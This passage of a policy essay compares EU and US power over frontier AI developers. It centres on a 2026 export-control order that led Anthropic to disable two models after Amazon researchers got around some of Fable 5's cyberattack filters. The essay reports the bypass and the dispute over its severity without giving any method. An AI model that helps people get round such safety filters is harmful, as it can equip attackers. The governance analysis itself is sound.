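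In late 2023, before the AI Act became law, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace its binding duties for developers of large models with self-regulation. At the time, France had a promising developer, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The three countries failed to remove the duties, though the final Act lets companies follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. Schwab and colleagues don't count Mistral among the frontier developers, so the Commission mostly regulates foreign companies. These companies have fewer European jobs they could threaten to cut, but they can ask their own governments for help.

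The United States has also used this kind of pressure against EU competition enforcement. In September 2025 the European Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising business when the EU's trade commissioner reportedly objected, because the EU was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, so American pressure may have delayed the decision but didn't prevent it. Trump then threatened a trade investigation.

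The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks the Commission's position is getting worse. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, governments could once regulate foreign technology companies because the subject drew little political attention, but this is no longer true for AI. He also points to repeated delays in carrying out the AI Act and thinks that enforcing it against the leading developers is politically fragile. The Commission has real legal powers and Google has no vote in Brussels, but the US government can still put pressure on the Commission through tariffs on European cars.

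The first large fine on an American AI developer will be a better test of the Commission's independence than the Act's text. Delays before then are ambiguous evidence, since European companies also lobbied for them and the Commission may have needed more time.

### The order that disabled two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying system. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defending computer systems. Anyone could use Fable, which had filters to block requests that might help with a cyberattack.

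Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's filters. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it disabled both models for everybody.

The government had used export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

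The order's legal basis was doubtful. People who use Fable online receive answers to their questions but never a copy of the model, and American export rules have generally treated online software as a service and not restricted it. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from everywhere. One company that used the models sued on 23 June.

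The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the method made Fable usable as a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more powerful model's full abilities. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor weaknesses and that every other model it tried, including some much less capable ones, could produce the same attack demonstration.

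In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The complaint was harder to dismiss because the government may have had political motives. Rozenshtein notes that the administration had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier whose products could endanger its customers, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. But Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the danger.

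Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the method in over 99 percent of cases, though it also rejects more harmless requests. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable returned the next day. As conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for these and future models, and report malicious use (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

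The order shows how much a national government can do to a company on its territory without needing an independent regulator. CAISI tested the old and new filters and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. But the order came from another part of the Commerce Department. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control office, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reports. As Majone's work would suggest, the government had no easy way to prove that it would have treated another company the same way, because it had no regulator independent of the White House.

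### What the Commission could have done

The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August, so it couldn't have fined Anthropic in June. If Amazon's report had reached it in the autumn, the Commission would probably have started by demanding documents from Anthropic. It could then have tested Fable itself or appointed outside experts to do so. If the tests confirmed a serious risk, it could have told Anthropic to improve the filters or withdraw the model from the EU.

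This would have taken much longer than one Friday evening. The Commission has to give reasons and let the company respond, and Anthropic could then have gone to court. If other available models could do the same things, a ban would have been hard to defend as proportionate. These safeguards protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they would be a serious disadvantage if a model made a dangerous attack easy.

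The result would also have applied only in Europe. Anthropic could have kept Fable running in the United States, and it might have offered a stricter version to Europeans. Researchers cited by Schwab and colleagues disagree about how often companies would offer different versions in different markets. Some expect the EU's rules to spread, because changing a model for each market is expensive. Others think companies can keep the same model everywhere and vary the paperwork. A separate filter like Anthropic's is probably fairly easy to vary too, since changing it doesn't require retraining the main model.

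American pressure might have been weaker than usual in this case, because a president who had just called an American model dangerous would have struggled to punish the EU for restricting it. The Commission would face a harder choice over a developer that the White House wanted to protect.

It could have done almost nothing about the actual order. European customers lost both models because of a decision in Washington that the Commission had no power to overturn. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and used it to argue that Europe needed its own AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that governments can regulate only within their borders, but a government that hosts a model's developer can switch off that model for the rest of the world.

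### What an international inspectorate could have done

An international inspectorate could have helped settle whether the method gave attackers anything they couldn't already get elsewhere, which the two sides disputed. With access to Fable and several rival models, inspectors could have repeated the test and published the results. CAISI had the skills to do this, but it belonged to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Foreign governments would have had more reason to believe an inspectorate that answered to neither Anthropic nor the department.

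The inspectors would have needed permission to use the model. Anthropic could have given it before 12 June, as it did when Britain's institute helped test Fable's filters before release. After that date, the order would have barred every inspector who wasn't American or a permanent US resident. A treaty might have guaranteed access, but only if the United States had accepted it in advance and then honoured it during a dispute over national security.

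International inspectors couldn't have taken Fable off the market, since even the draft superintelligence treaty lets the United States veto the technical body's decisions. If they had found Fable dangerous and the US government had disagreed, their main way to apply pressure would have been a public report. The Commerce Department could still have kept the controls in place even if the inspectors had found Fable harmless.

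Under the certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues, auditors would have had to judge whether the United States had a competent AI regulator at all. By November, the US testing centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing, and the government's strongest power over AI models rested on a disputed use of export law. Auditors could reasonably have refused to certify the country, but other governments would have hesitated to impose the trade restrictions that follow a refusal.
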